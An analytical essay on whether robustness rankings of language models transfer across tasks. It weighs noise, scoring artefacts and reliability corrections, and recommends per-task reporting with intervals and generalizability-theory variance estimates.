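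Within this benchmark, the order of the models is largely what we would expect if robustness came from mastering the task. The published scores give the chance that four tries at the same question will produce a mixture of right and wrong answers, which ranges from 0.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 31.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Ranking the 18 models by that chance gives almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy (a correlation of 0.97). Some of this agreement is unavoidable, since a model that is nearly always right can rarely give mixed answers. But models of similar accuracy still differ. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Hydrogen were right on 93.4% and 92.5% of single tries, yet Hydrogen was almost twice as likely to give mixed answers (7.2% against 3.8%).

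Rankings by the share of families with no failures also transfer well between subjects, with a correlation of 0.90 between mathematical and vision questions, although Hydrogen drops more on vision questions than any other model. This agreement is not evidence of a separate robustness trait, because the measure requires correct answers and general capability alone could produce the same result.

Much of the disagreement about mastery is over what the word means. Faghih and colleagues separate the questions a model gets right in at least one wording from those it gets right in all of them, and describe the difference as knowledge that the model has but cannot reach reliably. If one right answer is enough for mastery, nearly all the models in Kelly and colleagues' study have mastered nearly every family, since they get at least one of 16 tries right, and mastery clearly does not guarantee robustness.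 If mastery requires every answer to be right, it includes robustness by definition, so we can't test whether mastery brings robustness. Average accuracy is a fairer measure, but it is also the one subject to the arithmetic effect.

### Changing robustness without changing accuracy

Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* that clearer prompts can make a model much steadier without making it more accurate, so mastering the task is not the only cause of robustness. They tested five small models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen-3 4B, each with and without training to follow instructions. They compared ten prompts that gave little or no instruction with ten that stated the task and the allowed answers.

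On the multiple-choice datasets, accuracy varied by 20–30% on average across the bare prompts and by only 2–3% across the clear ones. Average accuracy was only 3% higher with the clear prompts. The researchers read each answer from the probabilities the model gave to the option labels. After a bare prompt, these probabilities could be so small that the choice was close to random. A robustness ranking made with bare prompts may therefore reflect how each model handles a missing instruction more than how well it knows the subject.

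Clear instructions did not always help. In some tests on AG News, a dataset of news stories to sort by topic, they lowered every model's accuracy. Adding two worked examples per category helped most reliably, especially in the models trained to follow instructions.

How much a model reasons before answering can also change its robustness, by different amounts on different tasks. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of mathematical and algorithmic families with no failures rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but the share for vision questions rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. The increase reversed which of the two tasks the model handled more reliably. Effort also changes how models rank. GPT-6.2 Astra led at the highest settings with 92.4%, but at low effort it fell to 74.3%, well behind Gemini 4 Neon at 86.8%. A fixed trait would not depend on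 a user setting. However, the change in Carbon is partly a gain in accuracy, so it is weaker evidence against mastery than the effect of clear prompts.

Training offers the most direct test. When a model learns from several phrasings of the same instruction, each phrasing pushes the model's parameters (its internal numbers) up or down. Sadrieh found that for 57% of the parameters, at least two phrasings pushed in opposite directions, and that simply averaging the pushes cancelled about a fifth of the total change. One of Sadrieh's remedies ignores the smallest pushes, finds the majority direction for each parameter and averages only the pushes in that direction. When all of a model's parameters could be trained, this kind of remedy nearly halved the variation between phrasings of the same example, with little loss of accuracy. Other methods raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce the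 variation. So training can improve either accuracy or robustness without improving the other by much.

Those results show that robustness is partly separate from mastery, but not that it is general. Two of the methods trained models explicitly for consistency. One rewarded similar outputs for different phrasings, and the other made the model's internal representations of those phrasings more alike. Sadrieh attributes the weak results of both to gains on the training data that did not carry over to new test data. Some kinds of robustness may also have little to do with task difficulty, since the Princeton agents handled failed tool calls and changed data formats about equally well at every difficulty level.

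## How much of a change in ranking is noise or a product of the scoring?

Noise and scoring probably account for a large part of the change in rankings, although nobody has measured the share. The reversal among RAND's judges could be due to chance because the gaps behind it are small. The correlations between exams in *CreditAudit* are consistent with both no transfer and strong transfer. Noise also makes two rankings look less alike than they are, so a low correlation is weak evidence that robustness fails to transfer. A scoring rule that rejects some correct answers can reorder the models on one task without changing their order on other tasks.

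### How rankings differ when nothing real has changed

Suppose that on each of two exams, model P's true rate of changing its answers is 20% and model Q's is 23%. With 100 questions per exam, each measured rate typically misses the true one by about 4 percentage points. If these errors are unrelated between the two models, the exams will rank P and Q in opposite orders about 42% of the time, even though P is steadier on both. With 1,000 questions per exam, this falls to about 10%. Two equally steady models would swap places half the time, regardless of exam length.

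Using few prompts has a similar effect. If scores follow a normal distribution, a spread of 3 points measured over ten prompts is compatible with a true spread of about 2.1 to 5.5 points. Ten of the 13 models in *CreditAudit* have GPQA spreads in that range, so a model in the middle of the table could belong almost anywhere in the ranking.

Very easy and very hard tasks also make models' robustness scores more alike, because they leave little room for accuracy to change. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put passages of made-up words before exam questions and measured how much each model's chance of answering correctly changed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-4.1 had the second-smallest change of eight models. Its accuracy there was only 3.8%, and the researchers warn that the small change may reflect this low accuracy more than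 real robustness.

Then there is selection. The model that comes first on a test is usually both good and lucky, and the luck does not carry over to the next test. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this on SWE-bench Verified, with 173 entries and 500 software tasks. They drew random samples of the tasks 5,000 times and ranked all the entries again each time. The two entries tied for first place, at 79.2%, stayed first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the samples, and the entry in third place came first in 26.4%. Thirteen entries belonged to a top group that the tasks could not separate. (Each sample held about 268 tasks rather than 500, which makes the order look somewhat less certain than it is.)

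Xu and colleagues studied accuracy, but a robustness ranking involves the same selection. The steadiest model on one exam will tend to look less steady on the next, even if every model's true steadiness stays the same. Anyone who then looks for the most dramatic fall will find one. Thirteen models form 78 pairs and three exams form three, so there are 234 chances to find two models swapping places.

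### Testing the judges' reversal

On the essays in PERSUADE, Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores had a standard deviation of 17.18 points across eight tests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's had one of 11.10. The usual way to compare two spreads is to square them and divide the larger by the smaller:

variance ratio = 17.18² / 11.10² = 2.4

With eight tests per judge, the variance ratio has to reach about 5 to be significant at the 5% level. On HarmBench the order reverses, and Gemini has the higher figure, at 17.17 to Claude's 11.13. The variance ratio is also 2.4 there, and with seven tests it would have to reach about 5.8, so neither difference is significant.

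This check is rough because it treats the two judges' scores as independent, even though Dev and colleagues gave both judges the same tests, most of them built from the same ten essays. A better check would compare the judges test by test.

Ten essays are also very few for measuring a spread. If a judge gives the expected score half the time, that rate will vary by about 16 points between sets of ten essays by luck alone. The variation is probably smaller here because the tests reuse the essays, but luck could still account for most of each judge's spread.

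The largest gap in the study is on FORTRESS, where Gemini's spread was 20.25 points and Claude's was 6.82. The ratio of their squares is 8.8, which chance would produce about one time in a hundred. Four judges form six pairs, which makes 18 such comparisons across three benchmarks. The simplest correction for this divides the usual 5% threshold by 18, so a result is significant only if chance would produce it less than 0.3% of the time. Even the FORTRESS gap does not meet that threshold.

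The reversed order of the judges is more suggestive than the size of the gaps, because two random orders of four are exact opposites only one time in 24. But nothing in the study indicates that the researchers predicted a reversal, and they would probably have remarked on other neat patterns too.

### What a correlation of 0.45 can tell us

The robustness rankings of the 13 models in *CreditAudit* had a correlation of 0.45 between GPQA and TruthfulQA. To get an approximate 95% interval, we convert the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly constant, add and subtract the margin of error, and convert back:

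z = ½ ln( (1 + 0.45) / (1 − 0.45) ) = 0.48

margin = 1.96 / √(13 − 3) = 0.62

The interval on this scale runs from -0.14 to 1.10, which corresponds to correlations from about -0.1 to 0.8. The data are therefore consistent with both unrelated rankings and very similar ones. With 50 models, the same correlation of 0.45 would have an interval of about 0.2 to 0.65, which would at least rule out zero.

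### Why noise hides agreement

This interval covers only the luck of which models the researchers tested. Errors in measuring each model do something different, because they pull the correlation toward zero on average. The reason takes a few steps. Treat each model's measured steadiness as its true steadiness plus a random error:

measured = true + error

The reliability of the measure is the share of the variance between models that comes from true differences:

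reliability = variance of true values / variance of measured values

If the errors on the two tasks are unrelated, they add nothing to the covariance between the tasks, which is the top half of the correlation. But they do increase the variance on each task, and so the bottom half. The result is

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √( reliability on task 1 × reliability on task 2 )

If the true correlation is 0.9 and both reliabilities are 0.5, we would observe 0.9 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.45. That happens to be the figure from *CreditAudit*. (The formula is for ordinary correlations and only approximate for rank correlations.)

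Dividing the observed correlation by the square root reverses the formula, but the result can be far too large when an estimated reliability happens to fall close to zero. Li and Ni (2026) show this in *Measured or Real?*, where they correlated two measures of how hard images are for a model to learn, separately for each of 100 image classes. In 70 classes, the corrected correlation was above 1 in absolute value, which is impossible, and the largest was about 24,000.

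One remedy is to correct for low reliability only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then to divide by the upper end of each one's confidence interval. In simulations with a true reliability of 0.2, this rule prevented a correction 94% of the time with 20 units and 12% with 500. In a robustness comparison the units are models, and the studies covered here include four to 34. So when reliability is low, researchers can seldom correct for it and need to measure each model better instead.

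### Split halves

Researchers can estimate a test's reliability by dividing its questions, prompts or datasets into halves, ranking the models on each half, and correlating the two rankings. Half a test is noisier than a whole one, so they adjust the correlation r upward with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r).

*CreditAudit* reports every model's score under each of the ten prompts, so the models can be ranked for robustness twice on the same exam, using five of the prompts each time. The table gives the correlation between the two rankings.

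| Exam | Odd-numbered against even-numbered prompts | First five against last five |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| TruthfulQA | -0.03 | 0.25 |

On TruthfulQA, the rankings from the two halves of the data hardly agree with each other, so the weak agreement between TruthfulQA and the other two exams means very little. The GPQA and MMLU-Pro rankings are more reliable. After the Spearman–Brown adjustment, the observed correlation of 0.52 between them corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.66 with the odd-even split and 0.88 with the other split, which shows how rough the correction is with 13 models. For TruthfulQA, the odd-even split gives a negative reliability, so the correction can't be calculated. Even these reliabilities may be too high, because both halves use the same questions and the choice of questions therefore affects both in the same way.

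With more data, some robustness rankings turn out to be reproducible. Frank and Afli (2026), in *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, tested 16 embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can compare meanings. They had a language model rewrite the texts in 32 datasets in eight ways, which they grouped into changes of style, length and language. Then they split the datasets at random into halves with a similar mix of tasks, 1,000 times, and correlated the models' rankings. The median correlations were:

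| Kind of change | English datasets | Multilingual datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and style | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Length | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Language | 0.96 | 0.93 |

These figures are high, and they support the researchers' view that the profiles belong to the models and do not depend on the choice of datasets. They are more limited as evidence that rankings transfer between tasks. They come from embedding models and may not hold for chatbots. Each half averages over several datasets, which removes much of the noise that affects a single exam. The halves also have the same mix of tasks, so the result shows only that a ranking repeats on similar work. A high figure was easier to get for language, at 0.96, because models trained only on English did far worse than the others when the language changed.

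Zhang and colleagues, who tested newer models, also measured each one carefully. They asked each question 20 times with the irrelevant text and 20 times without it. Even with that many runs, if a model is right half the time on a question, its accuracy on that question would appear to change by about 13 percentage points on average when the text had no effect. They estimated this noise by comparing random draws from the runs without the text, and subtracted it.

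Ranking the eight models (including GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Large 3) by the remaining movement gives correlations of 0.79 between MMLU-Pro and GPQA, 0.86 between MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, and 0.67 between GPQA and SimpleQA. The correlations with Humanity's Last Exam, where accuracy is close to the floor, range from 0.42 to 0.83. Most of these correlations are higher than those in *CreditAudit*, as we would expect if noise had weakened the *CreditAudit* correlations. But eight models is a small sample, and the perturbation was different, so better measurement may not fully explain the increase.

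### When the scoring moves the models

A typical automatic test accepts answers only in a fixed form, so a correct answer in another form gets no credit. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, asked how much of models' apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from this kind of scoring. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4.1 mini, under 12 prompt templates. They scored the answers both with the usual rigid rules and with an LLM judge that was given the correct answer.

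The table gives the average correlation between the models' accuracy rankings under two different templates. The same models appear in both columns of a row.

| Dataset | Models | Rigid scoring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
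| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The judge made no difference on MATH because the rigid scorer was already good. It simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equivalent. On NarrativeQA, the rigid score counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets half credit when the reference answer is "50 years". On the three multiple-choice exams, the rigid method compares the probabilities that a model gives to the answer options and does not score a written reply.

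Scoring can reorder models on one task only. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 had a score spread of 28 points under rigid scoring, while Qwen2 7B was the only open model whose spread did not rise much. Ranked by those spreads, Qwen2 would be far more robust than Gemma. With the LLM judge, Gemma was slightly steadier, with a spread of 0.46 points against Qwen2's 0.59. A researcher who used rigid scoring on both ARC-Challenge and MATH could therefore see Gemma's rank change between the two and conclude that its robustness depends on the subject, when the scorer had caused the difference.

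In a human check by Hua and colleagues, models' answers changed with the prompt template, although many of the changes cancelled out in the total score. Annotators marked answers to 50 questions from each dataset under all 12 templates. On GPQA Diamond, Gemma 2's answers were all correct or all incorrect for only 52% of the questions, and on MATH the figure for GPT-4.1 mini was 68%. The paper's conclusion that prompt sensitivity may be more an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in the models goes further than these results support.

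Better scoring also can't remove all the noise from tasks that have several good answers. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that two evaluations of the same models will not correlate perfectly if each answer must exactly match one reference drawn at random from the acceptable ones. A benchmark with fixed references hides this problem because it repeats the same arbitrary choice every time.

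Scoring can also create false agreement. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. In some cases, benchmarks with the same design, such as the same answer format, agreed more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. Two robustness rankings may likewise match because both tests use multiple-choice questions.

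### Checks for a claimed reversal

If model P appears more robust than Q on one task and less robust on another, a researcher should first check whether the reversal could be noise by resampling the questions. This means drawing questions at random from each task, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the gap between P and Q a few thousand times. Each draw should keep both models' answers to a question together, because models often have trouble with the same questions and separate draws would exaggerate the noise. The reversal is unlikely to be noise if the 95% interval for the gap is entirely above zero on one task and entirely below it on the other. Two models that are equally robust on both tasks would show such a reversal only about once in 800 comparisons.

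Resampling questions doesn't test the effect of prompt choice, so the second check is to write new prompts. Li and Ni did this after comparing 15 small open models on ARC-Easy, an easier set of school science questions. Under four new wordings, the result reversed in one of the 93 pairs of models that had a clear winner. Li and Ni also compared each model with itself, using half of its prompts against the other half, so any winner was false. A method that averaged over different prompt settings produced a false winner in 18.7% of these tests, and their stricter method did so in 3.6%.

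Rerunning the original prompts also helps, because it shows how much the ranking changes even when the prompts stay the same. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for models that review scientific papers, included such a rerun. Paraphrasing the prompts left the ranking largely unchanged even on its most prompt-dependent measure (a Kendall's tau of 0.87), and no two systems that traded places had clearly different scores under the original prompts.

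Third, a second scorer should mark the same answers. If the reversal disappears, it came from the scoring. The second scorer can be an LLM judge, but its verdicts can change with the wording of its instructions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini preferred the same response under two wordings on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1 mini did so on seven. Those judges had to choose the better of two responses, which is harder than comparing an answer with a reference. When Hua and colleagues checked an LLM judge against people, it agreed closely with them on most datasets but less well on NarrativeQA, where the people also disagreed more with one another.

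Finally, the researcher has to correct for the number of comparisons, including those left out of the paper. Holm's method, which Frank and Afli use, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 78 pairs, the smallest must be below 0.05/78, the next below 0.05/77, and so on until one fails. Li and Ni instead widen their intervals so that all the intervals on a benchmark are right at once 95% of the time.

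With that correction, Li and Ni compared 270 pairs of models on four benchmarks, with and without two worked examples in the prompt. The same model was more accurate in both settings in 221 pairs, 33 pairs were undecided, and 16 were real reversals. Fifteen of the 16 involved a single model, Llama 3.2 3B, which did much worse with the examples. When the researchers gave it the same two ARC-Easy examples as earlier turns of a conversation instead of as part of the question, its accuracy on that benchmark rose from 67% to 89%. The ARC-Easy reversals were therefore statistically significant but depended on where the examples were placed in the prompt.

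## How should variation across tasks be reported?

Researchers should report each model's consistency on every task separately, because averaging scores across tasks can make a model look steadier than it is on any one of them. They should also report how much the gaps between models depend on the task, and how many tasks, prompts and runs they used.

### What one average hides

*CreditAudit* gives each of its 13 models an overall score spread as well as a spread on each exam. For the overall spread, Song and colleagues average a model's three exam scores under each of ten system prompts and take the standard deviation of those averages. Seed 1.6 Flash has the lowest overall spread, 0.63 points, but its spreads on GPQA, TruthfulQA and MMLU-Pro are 1.91, 2.72 and 1.49, all more than twice as large.

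Averaging always shrinks movements that do not happen together. If the three exam scores moved independently from prompt to prompt, the overall spread would be

√(1.91² + 2.72² + 1.49²) / 3 = 1.21

If the model's scores on the three exams always rose and fell together, the spread of its average score would be 2.04, the plain average of the three spreads. The actual spread was 0.63, well below both that figure and the spread expected if the scores varied independently. Prompts that raised the model's score on one exam tended to lower it on another, so the changes partly cancelled in the average.

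Some of this cancelling is probably luck. If the movements were independent, only about one model in 60 would have an overall spread this low, but Seed 1.6 Flash is the lowest of 13, and the lowest of several models is more likely to be this low by chance than any single model is. The overall spread is below the figure expected from independent movements for seven of the models and above it for six, so cancelling is not a general tendency.

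A user with only one task doesn't benefit when gains on some tasks cancel losses on others. If the user's work resembles TruthfulQA, changing the system prompt typically moves the score by 2.72 points, and a simultaneous gain on MMLU-Pro doesn't help. Even a company that does all three kinds of work may not benefit, because an extra correct answer for one customer doesn't make up for a wrong answer given to another.

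Using the overall spread can even reverse the order of two models. Song and colleagues convert this spread into a grade styled like a credit rating, from AAA for the steadiest quarter of the models to BBB for the least steady.

| | GPQA | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro | Overall spread | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 3.77 | 3.45 | 3.84 | 1.51 | AA |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 3.74 | 2.69 | 1.75 | 2.25 | BBB |

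GLM-4.5 Air is steadier than GLM-4.5 on all three exams, though only slightly on GPQA. Yet Air gets the lowest grade and GLM-4.5 gets the second highest. Averaging the three exam spreads would avoid this reversal, giving 2.73 for Air and 3.69 for GLM-4.5. But that average can also hide a large spread on one exam, so the separate figures are still needed. Song and colleagues publish those figures and warn that a model with a low overall spread may still be fragile on the exam closest to a user's work.

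### Separating the model from the task

Educational researchers faced a similar problem when they ranked students on essays and practical work, since a student who does well on one assignment may do badly on the next. They developed generalizability theory, which splits the variation in scores into parts. For language models, it can be written as

score = overall mean + model + task + model-by-task interaction + residual

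The model term is how far above or below the other models a model scores, averaged over all tasks of the kind. The task term is how easy a task is for every model, so it does not affect the ranking. The interaction is how much better or worse a model does on a task than its average and the task's difficulty would suggest. The residual is everything else, including variation between runs.

The score can be accuracy or consistency, but a robustness ranking requires consistency. Measuring consistency takes more than one answer, so each "run" in the formulas below is a complete measurement of consistency, such as one made on a fresh set of paraphrases.

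Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, explains that the interaction variance measures how much the order of test takers differs between essay prompts. This is only approximate, because there can be an interaction even when the order stays the same. For example, one model might score 90% on both of two tasks while another scores 80% on the first and 50% on the second. A report therefore needs the ranks as well as the variance.

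The variances show how far to trust a ranking based on average scores. With V for variance, T tasks and R runs per task, Brennan's generalizability coefficient becomes

dependability = V(model) / ( V(model) + V(interaction)/T + V(residual)/(T × R) )

The result is roughly the correlation to expect between the models' averages on these tasks and their averages on the same number of new tasks of the same kind. Suppose the variances are 4 for the model, 8 for the interaction and 8 for the residual:

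| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs per model | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 32 | 32 | 0.33 |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.33 |
| 8 | 4 | 32 | 0.76 |
| 32 | 1 | 32 | 0.89 |

Adding runs reduces only the residual, while adding tasks also reduces the interaction. With one task, dependability cannot exceed 4 / (4 + 8), or 0.33, no matter how many runs are added. That limit is also the expected correlation between two tasks measured without noise, so it estimates how well a ranking transfers.

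The last row gives the most dependable ranking for a fixed number of runs. But with only one run per task, researchers cannot separate the interaction from the residual, and a chance failure looks like a weakness at that task. To measure the interaction, they need at least two runs on each task.

A ranking's dependability also depends on whether it is meant to cover only the tasks tested or others like them. In Brennan's example, writers answer three essay prompts and two raters grade every essay. The variance is 0.25 between writers, 0.15 for the interaction between writer and prompt, 0.04 for the interaction between writer and rater, and 0.12 for the residual. If the prompts stand for many others that the test could have used, the error in ranking the writers is 0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/6 = 0.09, and the coefficient is 0.25/0.34, or 0.74. If these three prompts are the only ones that matter,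 the writer-prompt interaction counts as a real difference between writers, and the coefficient rises to (0.25 + 0.05)/0.34, or 0.88. Similarly, a company that has tested every task it needs can trust its average ranking more than a benchmark author can when making claims about tasks in general.

Early studies of practical tests found that the choice of tasks affected scores much more than the choice of raters. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) analysed tests such as one in which fifth- and sixth-graders used batteries and bulbs to work out what was inside sealed boxes. Raters could learn to grade this work consistently, but students' results varied so much from task to task that a reliable score needed many tasks. The paper reports the same pattern in school mathematics and in tests of military job skills.

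*Generalizability theory and example* reports a California science test with five practical tasks, in which the student-by-task variance was 0.493 and the student-by-rater variance was zero. The order of the students was therefore much the same whichever rater scored them, but quite different from task to task.

Shavelson and colleagues also compared four ways of assessing students on the science tasks: watching them work, reading their notebooks, simulating the task on a computer, and asking short written questions. The results depended on the method as well as the task. This is a reason not to use multiple-choice results as a substitute for results in other formats, although the evidence comes from children.

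### How large the interaction is for language models

The 39 exam spreads in *CreditAudit* give a rough estimate of how dependable a robustness ranking is. The variance between models is 0.98, and the combined variance of the interaction and residual is 1.9. This gives a dependability of 0.34 for a ranking on one exam and 0.61 for a ranking on the average of three. Reaching 0.8 would take about eight exams. Leaving out Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose spread on MMLU-Pro was 11.07, hardly changes the dependability for one exam or three.

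*CreditAudit* has only one spread for each model and exam, so its interaction and residual cannot be separated directly. But for the 12 models other than Flash-Lite, the error from using only ten prompts would account for about three quarters of their combined variance, so using more prompts per exam would help a lot too.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied the same theory to the safety scores of five models on four benchmarks. It also varied the scaffold, the software around a model that controls how it works through a task. The model-by-benchmark interaction made up about 59% of the random variance. Even with 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds, the projected dependability was only 0.51, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. Five models are too few to show whether the average ranking would be useless or very good, so a report should give an interval for dependability too.

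"Task" can mean a whole benchmark or a single item in it. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analysed an agent leaderboard and found that the interaction between models and single items was larger than the average difference between models. The interaction between models and whole benchmarks was smaller. An agent may therefore be unusually good at some items and bad at others even if its benchmark averages look similar. A report has to state whether the interaction it gives is between models and items or between models and benchmarks.

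Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, found a similar pattern when models rated whether language learners' replies were socially appropriate. The largest source of error was that models differed in which replies they rated highly. Spreading the ratings over several models and prompts improved them most, and adding runs improved them least.

### Unevenness between tasks and variation between runs

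A model's scores can vary widely because it is good at some tasks and bad at others, or because its results change when it repeats the same task. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure these separately. It tests 12 models with a plain prompt, and separately tests ten reasoning strategies on one model, GPT-4.1 Nano, ranging from answering directly to exploring several lines of reasoning and keeping the best. A later version of the paper includes newer models such as GPT-5.4 mini. The six tasks are a number puzzle, programming, questions that combine facts from several documents, college science, Humanity's Last Exam and sonnet writing. The researchers ran each combination up to 30 times.

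Scores on a number puzzle and on sonnets are not directly comparable, so the researchers rescaled them. For each run, they subtracted the task's average score and divided by its standard deviation, both taken over all the systems. They then calculated two measures:

- Global Noise is the variance of all of a system's rescaled scores, pooled over the tasks. It is high if the system does well on some tasks and badly on others.
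- Run Noise is the variance of its rescaled scores within each task, averaged over the tasks. It is high if reruns of the same task give different results.

It is useful to report both variation between runs of the same task and variation across tasks. DeepSeek R1 scored zero on sonnets in all ten runs, so its sonnet score didn't vary between runs, but the zeros made its results across tasks more uneven.

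However, the published values of the two measures are not reliable. Global Noise includes the variation within tasks, so with equal numbers of runs it should be at least about as large as Run Noise, but in the study's tables Run Noise is larger for all 22 systems. According to the text, models with more of one kind of noise also tend to have less of the other, but the published values for the 12 models have a positive rank correlation of 0.93. Researchers can still use the distinction between the two kinds of noise without relying on these figures.

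The study also divides the variation in item scores among several sources. Reruns account for only 0.6% of the variation for models and 1.2% for strategies, but these small percentages do not show that one run is enough. They include only differences that made a whole run better or worse. Changes in opposite directions on individual items are counted in the unexplained part, which is about a quarter of the total. On the multi-document questions, o4-mini scored higher than Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 88% of comparisons between single runs, and the best strategy beat its closest rival in only 77%.

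A single interaction variance also averages over all pairs of tasks, and some pairs may agree much more closely than others. In *ReasonBENCH*, models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam and college science had a correlation of 0.94, while their scores on the number puzzle and the multi-document questions had a correlation of 0.12. These correlations are for quality rather than robustness, but they show why a report should include the results for each task, so that readers can compare any two.

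### How the weights decide the winner

Any overall score gives each task a weight, and equal weights are also a choice. In the preprint of *FormInv*, their study of reworded theorems, Thomas and Thomas claimed that some weighting of the kinds of rewording would produce any ranking of their nine models. Their reason was that no model was best on every kind. The reason does not support the claim, as three models with scores on two tasks show:

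| Weight on task 1 | Model X (1, 0) | Model Y (0, 1) | Model Z (0.4, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

No model is best on both tasks, and neither X nor Y beats Z on both, but Z cannot rank first under any weighting of the two tasks. If task 1 has weight w, X's weighted average is w and Y's is 1 − w. The larger of these is always at least 0.5, and Z scores below 0.5 on both tasks. An even blend of X and Y would score 0.5 on each task and so beat Z on both. Only four of the six possible orders can therefore occur. If Z scored 0.6 on both tasks, it would rank first under equal weights.

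The later version of the paper makes the weaker claim that designers implicitly choose a weighting when they choose which kinds of rewording to include, and that this weighting determines the ranking. This is correct, because if no model is best on every kind of rewording, at least two models can come first, depending on which kind gets all the weight.

For example, when Thomas and Thomas reversed the order of a comparison, such as by writing "0 ≤ √x" instead of "√x ≥ 0", GPT-4o made no errors and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 16.7% of the time. When they replaced a term with its definition, GPT-4o failed 10% of the time and Sonnet 6%. In a weighted average of the two rates, Sonnet fails less often only if reversed comparisons get less than about 19% of the weight. However, that exact threshold isn't reliable, because some kinds of rewording were tested on only about 25 items, and Sonnet's failure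 rate on reversed comparisons fell to 8.3% on a larger set of theorems.

The method of combining tasks matters as well. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, compare several methods, including these two:

- The mean score is the average of a model's scores over the tasks.
- The mean win rate is the share of models that a model equals or beats on each task (counting itself), averaged over the tasks.

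The mean score depends on how far apart the models are on each task, while the win rate depends only on which model is ahead. Suppose model P gives consistent answers 91% of the time on four tasks and 60% on a fifth, while model Q does so 90% of the time on the first four and 85% on the fifth. Q has the higher mean, 89% to 84.8%. But P has the higher win rate, 0.8 to 0.2, because it leads by one point on each of four tasks and its 25-point deficit on the fifth counts as only one loss. The win rate therefore hides the size of P's drop on the fifth task, which a robustness report should show.

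A win rate also depends on which other models are in the comparison. In the earlier invented table, models A and B both have a mean consistency of 80% and a win rate of 0.75. Removing model D raises A's win rate to 0.78 and lowers B's to 0.67, although neither model's answers have changed. A loses nothing because it was already last on essays, while B loses its wins over D on the other two tasks.

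Stanford's HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, first used win rates because its tasks had different scoring scales, which were hard to average. In 2025, its new HELM Capabilities leaderboard used mean scores instead, because win rates depend on which models are compared and can change a lot when scores change slightly.

Win rates do have the advantage of being harder to manipulate. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on directly to put it at the top of a leaderboard. On MMLU's 57 subjects, with 22 models, the typical model needed 16 subjects under the mean score and 44.5 under the win rate. The calculation assumes that the model gets perfect scores on the tasks it is trained on and that the training doesn't lower its scores on the others, so the real numbers would probably be higher.

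The mean is usually the better summary of robustness across tasks if every task uses the same measure of consistency and the same number of variants. The report should also give the result for each task beside the mean.

### What a full report looks like

The invented figures below show a full report for model A. Brackets contain 95% intervals or, for ranks, the range that remains plausible when the items are resampled.

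| Model A | Multiple choice | Short factual answers | Essay grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as the same answer | Same option | Same meaning | Same score from 1 to 6 |
| Accuracy | 84% (81–87) | 71% (67–75) | 62% (58–66) |
| Same answer on all five reruns | 97% (95–98) | 94% (92–96) | 71% (67–75) |
| Same answer under all five wordings | 92% (90–94) | 90% (87–93) | 58% (54–62) |
| Rank under rewording, of four models | 1 (1–2) | 1 (1) | 4 (3–4) |
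| Number of items | 500 | 500 | 500 |

Accuracy has to be reported alongside consistency because a model can be consistently wrong. Reruns of the same prompt show how much of the change under rewording would have happened anyway. On essays, A gives different scores to 29% of the items across these reruns, so rewording is not the only cause of its inconsistency.

The width of the intervals depends mainly on the number of items. Thomas and Thomas calculate that a consistency of about 75% has a margin of 12 points with 50 items, 8 with 100 and 6 with 200. More runs also narrow the interval around an average score. For the models in *ReasonBENCH*, the typical interval was about 5 points wide with three runs, 3.2 with ten and 1.9 with 30.

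A second table describes the comparison as a whole:

| All tasks | |
|---|---|
| Model A's worst task | Essay grading: 58%, 13 points behind the best model |
| Range of model A's ranks | 1 to 4 |
| Variance between models | 0.7 |
| Variance of the model-by-task interaction | 24.5 |
| Residual variance | 3.2 |
| Dependability of the three-task average | 0.07 |
| Prompts | Full text of all five wordings for each task |
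| Runs | Number of reruns, randomness setting, model version and date |

The variances are in squared percentage points and come from the invented scores of all four models. The interaction variance is about 35 times the variance between models, so the order of the averages is almost useless for predicting how the models would rank on three new tasks. The variances are very uncertain with so few models and tasks, and a real report should give intervals for them.

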